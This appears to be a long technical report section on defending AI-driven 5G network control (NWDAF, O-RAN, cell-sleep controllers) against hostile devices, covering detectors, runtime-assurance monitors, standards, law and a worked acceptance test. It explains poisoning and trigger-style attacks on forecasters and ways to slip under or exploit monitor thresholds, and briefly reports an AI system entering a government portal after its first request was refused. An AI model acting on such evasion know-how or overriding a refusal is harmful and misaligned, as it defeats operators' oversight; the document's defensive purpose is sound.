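If the network blocked every flagged device automatically, it would disconnect about ten honest customers for each hostile device. Some of those customers' devices might be alarm systems or payment terminals. Repeated checks would disconnect more honest customers. If an honest device has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each day, its chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 26 per cent.

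Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would barely help, because nearly all the errors are false alarms from the much larger group of honest devices. For half the flagged devices to be hostile, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent. Another check with the same error rates, applied only to flagged devices, would leave about 98 hostile and 10 honest ones. This result assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but checks that both react to poor reception would often flag the same honest phones. The same detector is far more useful where hostile devices are common. If one device in ten in a cell were hostile, about 92 per cent of those flagged would be hostile.

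This matters for NWDAF because the standard includes an analysis of abnormal device behaviour. *Towards NWDAF-enabled Analytics and Closed-Loop Automation in 5G Networks* (2025) presents this analysis as a way to automate detection and countermeasures. Automatic blocking would also give attackers a new way to cut off customers. Someone with a cloned SIM could behave suspiciously until the network blocked the real customer.

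False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. The network could ignore a suspicious report and use its own measurement, leave the device out of the next training set, or ask for further evidence before blocking it. *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026), a study of warnings exchanged between vehicles, describes a check that compares a vehicle's stated position with the distance estimated from its signal. The check discards implausible reports without penalising the sender. The researchers tried a penalty but rejected it because measurement noise lowered the trust scores of honest vehicles.

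### Handing control to a fixed rule

The operator can also limit the consequences if the learned controller fails. In runtime assurance, the design that Al-Eryani analyses, a monitor watches the network and hands control to a simple, verified rule when conditions approach a limit. The monitor has to act while the rule can still bring the network back to safe conditions, so its threshold must be well before the limit. This protects against a wide range of failures because the monitor can act without identifying the cause of the controller's bad decisions. However, if the controller wastes only a little capacity every hour, the network may never reach the threshold.

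The monitor also needs trustworthy inputs. Suppose it has four separate figures for a cell's load, and an attacker may control any two. Two figures put the load at 60 per cent and two at 95 per cent. Either pair could be false, so the monitor cannot determine whether the cell is close to its limit. With a fifth figure, at least three would be true and agree, so the monitor could use the majority value. Al-Eryani proves more generally that, when measurements are free of noise, a monitor can tolerate q corrupted inputs without unnecessary interruptions only if it can still determine whether the network is safe after losing any 2q of its inputs.

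He simulated an attacker who controlled two of eight inputs and also influenced the learned controller. A monitor that relied on a single plausible load estimate, chosen by the attacker, never reacted, and the load passed its limit at step 16. A monitor that used the worst load consistent with its inputs switched to the fixed rule at step 13, in time to keep the network safe. Without an allowance for the age of its measurements, the second monitor switched at step 18, which was too late.

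A drawback of the cautious monitor is that an attacker can force it to switch to the fixed rule whenever she chooses. If the learned function saves energy by putting cells to sleep and the fixed rule keeps them awake, she can cancel the savings without disrupting service.

*SafeSlice* (2025) describes a less drastic option for slicing, a safety layer that predicts whether the controller's proposed allocation would breach an SLA and, if so, substitutes the closest allocation predicted to comply. The layer makes this prediction with another learned model that uses the state of the slices, so false measurements could cause errors in both the controller and its safety layer.

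*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that such checks can use only part of a control loop's duration, because the controller also needs time to decide and act. Comparing a value with a limit may be quick, but looking for conflicts between several controllers can take longer. Lu and colleagues place formal verification of a policy in the non-real-time RIC and checks during use in the near-real-time RIC.

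### Attackers who know the defence

Suppose a detector flags any phone whose reported signal differs from the network's estimate by more than 6 decibels. It might catch every hostile phone in an attack that always adds 10 decibels, but an attacker who knows the threshold can add 5.9 and escape detection every time. The operator then needs to know how much harm 5.9 decibels can do, and can't learn this from the detection rate against the original attack. Attackers may learn a threshold from a product manual, a former employee or repeated trials, so a defence that depends on secrecy may not work for long.

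Most of these defence studies did not test an attacker who tries to evade the defence. In *Breaking Boundaries*, the attack targeted the undefended forecaster and was not designed to fool the classifier. Losada and colleagues used an existing poisoning attack that was not adapted to the voting. Ganiuly and colleagues tested fixed manipulations. Al Atiiq and colleagues used clustering to separate clones that followed a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues varied how readily the backdoor activated but did not design triggers to evade their search.

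Uddin and colleagues came closer by putting the trigger in the ordinary measurements, where their linear filter mostly failed. They didn't test the autoencoder against an attacker who redesigns the trigger to evade it, so its recovery rates of 95 to 100 per cent may overstate how well it works.

When Zhai and colleagues let their attacker adapt to the retrained channel-feedback networks, retraining recovered less than half of the lost data rate. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026) also reports a test against an adaptive attacker, but for road traffic forecasts. It notes that such attackers have often broken detection and cleaning defences in other fields.

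Al-Eryani's result is the most general, because his proof covers every possible monitor that uses the same inputs, including one that knows the attacker's strategy. But the proof assumes that the attacker has an exact model of how load moves between cells. When he gave the attacker a model with errors of 0.5 per cent, the attack became detectable in 76 per cent of trials, and with errors of 1 per cent it became detectable in 92 per cent. An attacker who controls only devices would find it hard to build a model that accurate, but an insider might already have one.

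## What standards, laws and operators require before production

Operators can choose which of these defences to install, if any, unless a law, a regulator or a contract sets a minimum. A technical standard normally binds only vendors that claim to follow it or have agreed to in a contract, and studies are not binding. In 3GPP's documents, "shall" indicates a requirement, "may" indicates permission and "is" indicates a statement of fact.

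Most of these documents deal with intruders, software flaws or leaked data. A hijacked phone has a valid subscription and sends correctly formatted reports, so the most relevant requirement would be a test in which authenticated devices send false data.

### False data in 3GPP's studies

In a draft security study of NWDAF, 3GPP (2021) warned that "the data used by AI/ML is not being subject to security controls", although the network itself was well protected. The draft covers small calculated changes to a model's input, poisoned training data and plainly false values. Attacks on image recognition usually rely on changes too small for a person to notice, but an attacker may not need to be so subtle with network models because few people look at the data they use. 3GPP proposed that analytics functions "shall be protected from processing unsanitized or tampered data".

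The same draft treats the security of data collected from devices as an authentication problem. It warns that an unauthenticated device might send erroneous data, and lists five potential requirements: mutual authentication, encryption, integrity protection, replay protection, and control over which functions may receive the data. One proposed solution meets all five with existing 5G mechanisms. However, these mechanisms don't stop a hijacked phone from sending false reports, because the phone still passes authentication.

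A year later, 3GPP (2022) described the device attack more directly in a draft study of AI in the radio network. The study covers energy saving, load balancing and mobility. Devices supply data for all three, so the draft warns that an attacker has a "potential control knob" over the network's energy use, load distribution and handovers. It also notes that the attacker may be unable to tell whether an attack is working. This attacker resembles the device-only attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues described the same year.

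The draft from 3GPP's *Study on the security aspects of Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML)* (2022) has "N/A" under potential security requirements against poisoning. 3GPP standardises a model's input and output data but leaves the model itself to vendors. Because the effect of poisoning depends on the model, the draft leaves countermeasures to whoever builds the model. The study has been under formal change control since June 2023, but it is still a technical report and creates no obligations.

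3GPP's *Study on security aspects of enablers for network automation* (2023) revisited NWDAF and examined six issues: exchanging data between operators when customers roam, choosing participants for federated learning, storing and sharing models, detecting misbehaving network functions, recognising applications, and detecting cyberattacks. None of them is specifically about false data from devices. However, the study accepts that trust in a network function "becomes invalid" if the function starts to misbehave, even if it has passed authentication, and the same reasoning would apply to a phone.

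A newer 3GPP study (2025), still a draft in November of that year, starts with how to secure the connection between a device and the function that collects its data. Securing this connection would protect the data on its way into the network but not on the device itself.

### What the finished specifications allow

Some of this work is now part of 3GPP's *Security architecture and procedures for 5G System*, which has an annex on network automation. Under one of its procedures, before a function can receive data, it must obtain an access token, a digital pass that specifies which service it may use. This limits which functions can read the data but does not check whether the data is true.

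3GPP's *Network Data Analytics Functional Description* comes closer to a defence against hostile devices. In its Release 18 version, NWDAF "is to detect and may delete" input data from devices that its analysis has marked as abnormal, and may then generate a new model. Under 3GPP's drafting rules, "may" makes deletion optional, and "is to" is weaker than "shall", which marks a firm requirement.

When the detector wrongly flags a device, deleting its data does less harm than blocking it. In the earlier example of 100,000 devices and a 99 per cent detector, deletion would leave one hostile device among the 98,902 that still supply data. The training set would lose the data of 999 honest devices, but nobody would lose service. The harm would be greater if those 999 were mostly phones at the edges of cells, because the model would then learn too little about poor reception.

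Deleting hostile traffic from the training data can also make a load forecast worse, because the network still has to carry that traffic for as long as it is being sent. In the earlier proxy example, hijacked equipment raised a cell's load from 11 to 20 per cent, and the cell sleeps when its forecast is below 15 per cent. If the operator deletes the proxy traffic while the equipment is still sending it, the forecast falls back to 11 per cent and the cell sleeps with a real load of 20 per cent.

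### The equipment test for NWDAF

Vendors can have their products tested under the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), run by the mobile industry association GSMA. Auditors examine how the vendor develops its products, and laboratories test the equipment against 3GPP's security assurance specifications. The scheme is voluntary, though a customer or a national regulator can require it.

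ETSI's *5G; 5G Security Assurance Specification (SCAS); Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF)* (2024) refers to 3GPP's general catalogue of tests for network equipment and adds one privacy requirement. Combining data from several sources could reveal a subscriber's personal information to someone who is allowed to see only the analysis. The tester therefore creates an account, retrieves some results and checks that they do not contain the subscriber's permanent identifier.

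The specification also applies the catalogue's robustness tests to NWDAF's interface. These include fuzzing, which sends malformed or unexpected messages to see whether the software fails. In Villa and colleagues' O-RAN database, fuzzing had uncovered 18 of the 20 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities that came from research papers. But a false measurement can be well formed. If an attacker's downloads raise a cell's load from 11 to 30 per cent, both numbers are valid and the software should accept either. An NWDAF product could therefore pass every test written specifically for NWDAF and still learn from poisoned data.

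### O-RAN's mandatory list

The O-RAN Alliance goes further in its written requirements. It specified security requirements for AI during 2024, and its 2026 security update lists them as mandatory for all parts of the architecture. They include secure data sourcing, data cleaning, poisoning prevention, adversarial training and robust models. A product must comply with them to meet the specification, but the alliance is an industry body and can't oblige operators to buy compliant products.

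The list mixes goals, such as preventing poisoning, with methods, such as adversarial training and model distillation. A product may fall well short of preventing poisoning, and the tests described earlier show that a vendor can apply either method without achieving much. An operator should therefore ask for the measured effect of each method on the product it is buying.

The update does not mention any test with false data from authenticated devices. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security work has concentrated on other attackers. Its account of 2024 stresses malicious insiders who work for foreign states, and since 2020 it has taken a "zero trust" approach, which assumes that no part of the network deserves automatic trust. When it polled its operator members in early 2025, their security priorities were encryption, the link to the radio unit, product certification, zero trust, the cloud platform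 and the management of digital certificates. Protecting learned models was not a separate priority.

Certification is now under way through an assurance programme that the alliance has set up with the GSMA's scheme. The alliance planned to write the first product specifications in 2026, for the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management system. Because the distributed unit receives devices' CQI reports, its specification would be a natural place for a false-data test. The first three products include the non-real-time RIC, as part of the management system, but not the near-real-time RIC.

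The alliance also plans to revise its risk assessment to reflect the protection its newer requirements provide. This is reasonable for products that meet those requirements, but an operator with older equipment could rely on a risk rating that is too low. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025) reproduces version 3 of the alliance's document, which had reached version 8 by February 2026. A contract that cites only the ETSI edition may therefore hold the supplier to an outdated list of threats.

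### General standards for AI security

ETSI's EN 304 223 is a voluntary baseline standard for AI in any industry. It sets security principles for AI systems from design to retirement, and grew out of a British code of practice published in January 2025. Under the standard, developers should consider attacks such as poisoning and test systems for security before release, and the organisation that runs a system should test it before deployment. An operator could satisfy the standard with a false-data test, but could also choose a different test, because the standard does not cover mobile devices specifically.

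NIST, the American standards institute, publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, most recently revised in 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of learning at which they occur. The taxonomy is guidance and sets no threshold that a system must meet. In procurement, it mainly gives buyers and suppliers shared definitions of evasion and poisoning. 3GPP cited an earlier version in its 2021 draft and noted that the draft's list of threats might need to be revised to match it.

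ETSI's *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025) is specific to the industry, but as a technical report, it is not binding. According to Villa and colleagues, reports from Germany, the EU and a group of four governments emphasise the absence of concrete protective measures for AI components in O-RAN.

### European, British and American law

The EU AI Act of 2024 places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which covers public mobile networks. Whether the duties apply to a network-management model depends on the meaning of "safety component".

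The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describe safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and safety. The infrastructure can function without them. One example is a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. The recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A scheduler, traffic forecaster, cell-sleep controller or detector of hostile devices would probably not be high-risk under this description.

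The opposite reading relies on the Act's formal definition, which also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A controller that switched off the only cell serving a village could prevent an emergency call. This reading is plausible for models that control coverage, but much less so for a model that divides spare capacity between two video streams. An operator would need a legal assessment of each function, because "network management" is too broad to classify as a whole.

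Under the Act, a system in this high-risk category must record events automatically, allow people to oversee and stop it, and resist attempts to alter its behaviour. Where appropriate, it must also be protected against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, but the Act prescribes no specific test for either. The original Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for this category, so an operator should confirm the date in the current amended text.

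The EU's main network-security law, the NIS2 Directive, applies whether or not a network uses AI. Operators must manage security risks, check that their measures work and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Member states had to turn the directive into national law by October 2024, and many were late. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An attack that causes a model to degrade service slightly for weeks might not meet that threshold.

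The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may also reduce the number of hijacked devices. It sets security requirements for connected products, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. It could make TV boxes with an open maintenance port harder to sell, but it will not remove the ones already in people's homes.

The United Kingdom has the closest thing to a binding test. Its Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 defines a security compromise to include anything that harms a network's availability, performance or functionality. Regulations made in 2022 require providers to test their networks at appropriate intervals by simulating, as far as possible, the techniques an attacker might use. The regulations do not mention learned models, but if false reports from phones are a realistic way to degrade a provider's network, leaving them out of the tests would be hard to justify. The regulator,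 Ofcom, can fine a provider up to 10 per cent of its relevant turnover.

In the United States, no federal rule appears to require such a test. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) interpreted a 1994 wiretapping law as requiring carriers to secure their networks, but withdrew that interpretation in November. Carriers must still report large outages, but that rule applies only after service has failed, and poor handovers would rarely trigger it.

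| Instrument | Status | Most relevant provision | Test with false data from authenticated devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3GPP security studies | Not binding | Describe tampered data and poisoning | None required |
| NWDAF functional specification, 3GPP | Technical standard | Optional deletion of abnormal devices' data | None required |
| NWDAF equipment test, ETSI | Voluntary unless a buyer or regulator insists | Data masking, malformed messages | None specific to NWDAF |
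| Security requirements, O-RAN ALLIANCE | Mandatory for compliant products | Prevention of poisoning, adversarial training | None named in the 2026 update |
| ETSI baseline for AI | Voluntary | Security testing before deployment | Possible, but not specified |
| NIST taxonomy | Guidance | Definitions of attacks | None required |
| EU AI Act | Law; strictest duties for high-risk systems | Resistance to poisoning and evasion | Possible, but not specified |
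| NIS2 Directive | Law, through national legislation | Risk management and incident reports | Possible, but not specified |
| UK telecoms security rules | Law | Tests that simulate attackers | Arguably covered, but not named |
| FCC outage reporting | Law | Reports of large outages | None required |

### Records, limits, approval and rollback

Operators' own demands are more practical, and most concern AI agents. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, asks how much autonomy operators can safely grant an agent if they cannot prove what it did, why, and whether it stayed within its boundaries. The article mentions a recent case in which an AI system entered an Australian government portal after its first request was refused. TM Forum wants to replace trust in such systems with proof. Daws (2026), in *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*, reports that the association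 urges operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions in production.

Suppliers have a similar list. In an interview series by RCR Wireless News, the network equipment maker Cisco says trust depends on visibility into the system, confidence scores and human validation, among other things. Cisco sells network automation, so it benefits if operators accept these features as enough.

These controls deal well with an agent that exceeds its authority, but a model misled by a device may stay within every limit. In the poisoned cell-sleep example, the forecast was 20.5 per cent and the threshold was 15, so the controller kept the cell awake. A log of that decision would be complete and give the correct reason, and the operator would have authorised the action. An investigator would also need the stored inputs and model version mentioned earlier, and a list of the devices that produced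 the traffic. O-RAN's mandatory logging rules require secure, time-stamped records of security events, including the identity of the component that generated each one. These rules help only in part, because an ordinary load reading is not a security event.

Human approval has a similar weakness. An engineer who sees only the forecast of 20.5 per cent will approve the decision, because it follows from that forecast. Approval adds protection only if the engineer has independent information, such as the load in neighbouring cells or a list of the devices responsible for the increase. A confidence score may not help, because a model can be very confident about a false input that resembles its training data.

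Rollback can restore a changed setting immediately, but undoing poisoned training takes more care. Suppose the cell's loads on the last four Tuesdays were 10, 12, 30 and 30 per cent, and the attacker caused both of the high values. Going back one week removes only the second. If the load on the Tuesday before those four was 11 per cent, the restored forecast is (11 + 10 + 12 + 30) / 4 = 15.75 per cent, and the cell still stays awake. The operator has to go back two weeks, or remove the two false peaks and recalculate the forecast. For this it needs old versions of the model and its data, and a good estimate of when the attack began.

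### Who should certify a learned function

The O-RAN Alliance argues for certification, saying in its 2026 update that operators want security tests that outside testers can use to certify a vendor's product. An operator that buys an xApp usually cannot read its code, and a small operator may have nobody who knows how to attack a model. With a shared test, one laboratory can test a product once for many customers, and buyers can compare products on the same terms. An outside tester also has less reason than the project's own managers to pass a function that is about to go live. TM Forum itself found operators' self-assessed autonomy levels too subjective, which shows why this independence matters.

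Telecompaper's *TM Forum to offer AI trust certification in partnership with Accenture* describes a multi-year agreement between the two organizations to benchmark the industry's governance and trust procedures, which will lead to a Trustworthy AI Governance Certification. Such a certificate can show that a company assigns responsibility, keeps records and reviews changes, but it would not by itself show how a particular cell-sleep model responds to 50 hostile phones. TM Forum and Accenture may both gain from demand for the certificate, as most certification bodies do.

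One argument for operators running their own tests is that the effect of poisoning depends on the model, and vendors may use several models for the same task. 3GPP gave this as its reason for setting no requirement against poisoning. The effect depends just as much on the operator's data. A laboratory might test a forecaster on traffic from a city centre, while the operator uses it along a motorway, where one parked van full of phones could make up a much larger share of the load. If the model retrains every week, the operator will use about 52 new versions in a year, none of them tested by the laboratory. Supporters of operator testing can also cite TM Forum's call for verification in production, which only the operator can carry out.

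A certifier can require a new test after every major change, but this would be slow and expensive if it meant weekly laboratory tests. An operator can instead hire outsiders to attack its system, but if it keeps the results private, other operators may unknowingly buy a product with the same weakness.

The disagreement is easier to settle for parts of a product than for the whole. Some parts stay the same between software releases, such as the check on incoming reports, the cap on each device's influence and the fixed rule that takes over near a limit. A laboratory could send false reports from authenticated test devices, measure how these parts respond, and publish results every buyer could use. The trained model and the local data keep changing, so the operator would have to test those itself and repeat the test after retraining. Vendors would have to make the fixed parts available for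 separate testing, and buyers could require this in their contracts without waiting for a new standard.

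## A worked acceptance test for a cell-sleep controller

Suppose an operator wants to install a learned controller that switches off lightly used cells at night and retrains on the operator's own data. Apart from any legal duties, the operator needs evidence that the controller saves energy without harming service, and that hostile devices cannot do much to reduce the savings or harm service. Numbers below without a named source are illustrative, and an operator would substitute its own.

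### How such a controller works and what it saves

When traffic is light, a cell-sleep controller switches off a site's capacity cells and leaves the coverage cell to take over their users.

In *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026) trained a controller of this kind on a month of data from a European operator. It decides whether each of seventy 5G cells can hand its traffic to the 4G cells at the same site and switch off. Every 15 minutes, a small LSTM uses the last two and a half hours of load on these cells to estimate the probability that the 5G cell will be needed next. The cell stays on if the probability reaches a threshold, so a lower threshold is more cautious. The operator can change the threshold without retraining the model.

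The controller achieved 63 to 96 per cent of the savings of an ideal schedule calculated in hindsight. For 5,000 cells, Reiss and colleagues estimate savings of 4.1 to 16.5 gigawatt-hours a year, depending on how strictly the operator protects service. They value the higher figure at €1.67 million, but at their stated price of €95 per megawatt-hour it comes to €1.57 million. Both estimates leave out the extra electricity that the 4G cells would use.

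Savings in live networks are smaller. GSMA's *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026) puts them at 5 to 15 per cent for AI energy management as a whole, including cooling and maintenance, and reports that most operators are still at an early stage. GSMA's case study *Ericsson* reports savings of up to 70 per cent in a trial with Vodafone UK, but that figure applies to radios during quiet hours, when they use only part of the network's electricity.

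### Setting the permitted harm

The operator should decide how much harm it will accept before it sees any results. A controller can waste energy by leaving a cell on, or harm service by switching off a cell that users need. For an earlier controller, Reiss, Camps-Mur and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Guided ML for Energy Savings*, limited the harm to service with a ratio:

wrong switch-offs / intervals in which the cell was needed ≤ γ

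The test used limits (γ) of 10, 5 and 3 per cent. A 5G cell counted as needed if the 4G cells could not give each user 15 megabits per second (Mbit/s) without it. On average, a cell was needed about 47 per cent of the time, or 318 quarter-hours a week, so a 3 per cent limit allows about 2.4 hours of mistakes per cell per week. At this setting, speeds fell short of the target by only 1.75 Mbit/s on average and were rarely below 10 Mbit/s. A limit therefore has to specify how severe mistakes may be as well as how often they may happen.

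The operator in this example sets two limits:

- **Service:** while a capacity cell sleeps, every active user must get at least 5 Mbit/s. The complete system may breach this for more than three minutes in at most 1 in 10,000 cell-nights, where a cell-night is one cell on one night.
- **Energy:** if 1 in 1,000 devices is hostile, these devices may cancel at most 30 per cent of the savings.

This stage is complete when the people responsible for the network and for customer contracts have signed both limits.

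### Listing the inputs

| Input | Origin | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the capacity cell | Base station's count | Devices in the cell, through traffic or false CQI reports |
| Load on coverage and neighbouring cells | Base stations' counts | Devices in those cells |
| Number of connected users | Base station's count | Devices that open connections |
| Service indicators | Base station's counts and phones' reports | Devices in the cell |
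| Thresholds, minimum speed, event calendar | Operator's settings | Staff, or an intruder with their access |
| Stored history | All of the above | Devices indirectly, insiders directly |

Some inputs are easy to overlook. Entel Peru's *RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization* (2026), which the operator prepared as evidence for TM Forum's autonomy assessment, describes a learned system that holds back new energy-saving settings for a cell after the cell's service has worsened. One indicator it checks is the share of phones' CQI reports that fall between 0 and 6. Hostile phones might therefore be able to keep a cell awake by sending false reports, even with little traffic.

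The list should also include base stations and their connections to the controller. *KPI Poisoning* rates false performance reports from these sources as high severity for energy saving. The list passes when every input has a known origin and engineers have tested what the controller does if that input is missing or wrong.

### Estimating the devices needed

Suppose a capacity cell sleeps when its predicted load is below 10 per cent, and it normally carries 6 per cent at 3 a.m. Extra traffic equal to 4 per cent of its capacity is enough to keep it awake. If the cell can carry 1 Gbit/s, that is 40 Mbit/s, which eight devices could produce at 5 Mbit/s each. A single TV box that moves a terabyte a day, like those in the earlier botnet reports, averages 93 Mbit/s and could keep the cell awake on its own.

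Load usually means the share of resource blocks in use, so a device with poor reception adds more load for the same traffic. If each block carries only a tenth of the usual data, 4 Mbit/s is enough to produce the load that normally takes 40 Mbit/s. A phone with a compromised modem could imitate poor reception by reporting a low channel quality indicator (CQI).

The number of devices needed in one cell determines what a scattered botnet can do. If a cell serves 300 devices at night and 1 in 1,000 is hostile, it contains an average of 0.3 hostile devices. With a random spread, the share of cells that contain at least one is

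1 − e^(−0.3) ≈ 26%

If one compromised device can keep a cell awake, the botnet can keep about a quarter of the cells awake, which is just within the energy limit. If it takes eight, almost no cell contains enough of them. But an attacker who transports many phones in a van can choose which cell to target, so the operator should repeat the estimate for hostile devices concentrated in one place.

### Wasted energy and a needed cell switched off

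Keeping a cell awake costs very little. Reiss and colleagues estimate that a sleeping 5G cell saves 133 watt-hours every 15 minutes. About 70 per cent of their controller's switch-offs fell between 9 p.m. and 7 a.m. Keeping one cell awake for those ten hours wastes 5.3 kilowatt-hours, or about €0.50 at their electricity price. Keeping 1,000 cells awake every night for a year would cost about €184,000.

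The more serious danger is a poisoned history that makes the model forecast low demand, so that the controller switches off a cell people need. An insider could do this by lowering the recorded loads. *Poisoning Attacks on Deep Learning based Wireless Traffic Prediction* (Zheng and Li, 2022) tested attacks in which malicious base stations altered their own traffic records. By default, they changed the records by up to 20 per cent of the range between their lowest and highest volumes. The attacks raised the forecasting error by more than 50 per cent.

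Hostile devices can only add traffic, so they would need an indirect way to make the controller forecast too low a load. For example, the attacker's phones could download heavily for ten minutes at 8 p.m. on many quiet evenings and never on busy ones. The traffic record would be accurate, but a model retrained on it might learn that such a burst comes before a quiet night. The attacker could then repeat the burst on the evening of a concert, and the controller might forecast a load of 6 per cent for a cell that needs to carry 40 per cent. Nobody appears to have tested this on a cell-sleep controller, but the attack that FRAME ranked highest for traffic steering also teaches a model to react to a trigger.

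Extra traffic in one cell can also distort the forecast for another. In *DEEXP*, Moghadas Gholian, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) added traffic at single base stations and measured the effect on forecasts that combine data from many stations. In the worst-affected tenth of cases, adding up to 10 per cent of the average traffic raised the error by as much as 50 to 100 per cent, and adding about 20 per cent raised it by 250 per cent. These errors could lead an operator to provide too little or too much capacity. The attack changes the model's current input and does not need to affect its training.

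Recent history can also influence a controller through its settings. Each day, Entel Peru's system combines several service indicators into a score and compares it with the past week's scores. If the latest score is clearly better, the system raises the load below which cells may sleep. An attacker could make service worse for a week and then stop, so the return to normal looks like an improvement. But the system would also have become more cautious during the bad week, so the two effects might cancel out. An operator can check whether they do by replaying such a week.

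### Replaying past data

In a replay, the controller makes decisions on recorded data that it did not see in training. Reiss and colleagues used two weeks for training, a third to set the threshold and a fourth for the final evaluation. Settings that met the limits in the third week sometimes failed in the fourth. With the earlier controller, Reiss and colleagues set limits of 10 and 5 per cent and measured 10.5 and 5.1 per cent on the unseen week. An operator that must stay within 5 per cent should therefore leave some margin when setting the threshold.

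Even the right answers in such a replay are estimates. The cells were on when the operator collected the data, so the group had to estimate how fast users' connections would have been without them, based on the 4G cells' load. Averages over 15 minutes also hide short peaks. Fourteen minutes at 4 per cent load and one minute at 80 per cent average about 9 per cent, which is below this example's sleep threshold.

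The controller passes if it wrongly switches the cell off in fewer than 3 per cent of the intervals when the cell was needed, in each of at least eight unseen weeks. The weeks should include a public holiday and a large local event.

### Attack trials

Testers can add hostile traffic to the same recordings, but only in ways that devices could cause. In this example they try one, ten and fifty hostile devices per cell, using steady downloads, timed bursts and false CQI reports. They run each attack on the current model and on a version retrained with the altered data. The poisoned share of the training data can be very small. *Distributed Attacks over Federated Reinforcement Learning-enabled Cell Sleep Control* (2023) simulated eight small base stations, one of which poisoned 5 per cent of its training data, or 0.625 per cent of the total.

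Testers can't try every combination, so they need a way to find the dangerous ones. Moghadas Gholian and colleagues chose which base stations to attack by estimating how much each input contributed to a forecast. Attacking only the most influential station did more damage than standard attacks that used the model's weights, and the most influential stations were not simply the busiest.

Another method uses a controller's past failures to choose the tests. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a program to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of a controller, which fail more often. They then tested the final version in the situations with the highest predicted risk. This only works if the final version fails in similar ways. In *End-to-End Performance Analysis of Learning-enabled Systems*, Namyar, Schapira and colleagues searched for cases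 where a learned traffic-routing system performs badly. They found that it could perform six times worse than the optimum, a much larger gap than its developers had found.

The controller passes if the energy loss stays within 30 per cent and no attack with up to ten devices per cell breaches the three-minute service limit while the fixed limits described below are active. Testers should also run each attack without the fixed limits to see how much the result depends on them. A separate trial should cover an insider who edits the load data, as in the attack by Gajjar and colleagues that switched off busy cells.

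### Running without control over the network

Next, the controller receives live data and records what it would do, but its commands don't reach the base stations. Engineers compare its decisions with minute-by-minute readings of the load that followed. They aim to show that breaches of the service limit are rare.

If the chance of a breach is p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

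(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of the left side is about −np, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trials without a failure, such as 1,000 cells for 30 nights. With one failure, the requirement rises to about 47,000 trials.

The trials have to be independent. The evaluation week used by Reiss and colleagues contained 47,040 quarter-hour decisions but only 490 cell-nights. Decisions for the same cell on the same night are closely related, so counting each one as a separate trial would greatly overstate the evidence. Cells can also fail together, for instance when a festival fills a district. If failures usually affect 20 cells at once, 30,000 cell-nights provide roughly as much evidence as 1,500 independent ones, and the bound is only 1 in 500.

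The bound also does not cover an attacker who chooses the conditions. Let P(x) be the probability that condition x arises in normal operation, and f(x) the probability that the controller fails when it does. Random trials measure the average:

p = Σ P(x) f(x)

If an attacker can create condition x, the controller fails with probability f(x), however rare x normally is. Suppose a traffic pattern always causes a failure but arises by chance on only one cell-night in a million. A test of 30,000 cell-nights has about a 3 per cent chance of including that pattern, but an attacker who knows it can produce it every night.

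Uesato and colleagues measured this difference on simulated humanoid robots trained to stand. The typical robot fell about once in 110,000 random trials, so it would have a 76 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without falling. A program that chose the starting positions found a fall after about 33 trials. The program had data from the robots' training. A device-only attacker would not have such data for a cell-sleep controller, so her search would probably take much longer.

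The controller passes this stage if no breaches occur in the equivalent of 30,000 independent cell-nights. The result covers only ordinary conditions, so it cannot replace the attack trials or the fixed limits.

### Hard limits outside the model

The fixed rule in this example wakes a capacity cell whenever the load on its coverage cell passes 50 per cent. Load readings arrive every minute and waking takes two minutes, so a sudden rise in demand could cause about three minutes of poor service. Once awake, the cell stays on for at least 30 minutes.

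That is not quite enough, because a misled controller could switch the cell off again as soon as the 30 minutes end. Users would then have poor service for 3 minutes in every 33, or 9 per cent of the time. The operator therefore adds a rule that after two forced wakes, a cell stays on until an engineer has investigated. This limits poor service to a total of about six minutes, well below the 43 bad minutes a month allowed in the earlier SLA example. An attacker can use this rule to keep cells awake, but that costs the operator only about 50 cents per cell per night.

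Engineers can test these rules by replacing the model first with a program that always orders sleep, then with one that switches the cell in and out of sleep as often as it can. The rules pass if both programs stay within the service limit during simulated surges in demand. A misled model is then unlikely to do worse than these programs, provided that the load readings are accurate.

The limits should be fixed, because an attacker can loosen limits that are calculated from recent performance. Entel Peru's system overrides the learned advice if an important service indicator is more than two standard deviations worse than its average over the past week. If throughput averages 20 Mbit/s with a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 18. Suppose an attacker congests the cell every other day, so that throughput alternates between 20 and 14. The first bad day triggers the override, but after about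 a week the average is 17, the standard deviation is 3 and the limit has fallen to 11, so a throughput of 14 no longer triggers it.

### Rollback and release to a few cells

Before the controller switches off any real cell, the operator should practise taking control away from it. The drill passes if staff can switch every trial cell back on within five minutes, even when the controller does not respond, and can restore a model and training data from before a simulated poisoning attack. Entel Peru's log is a useful template for the records because it shows when the system generated each setting, when it tried to apply it and which worsening indicator held it back. The operator should also record the model version and the inputs.

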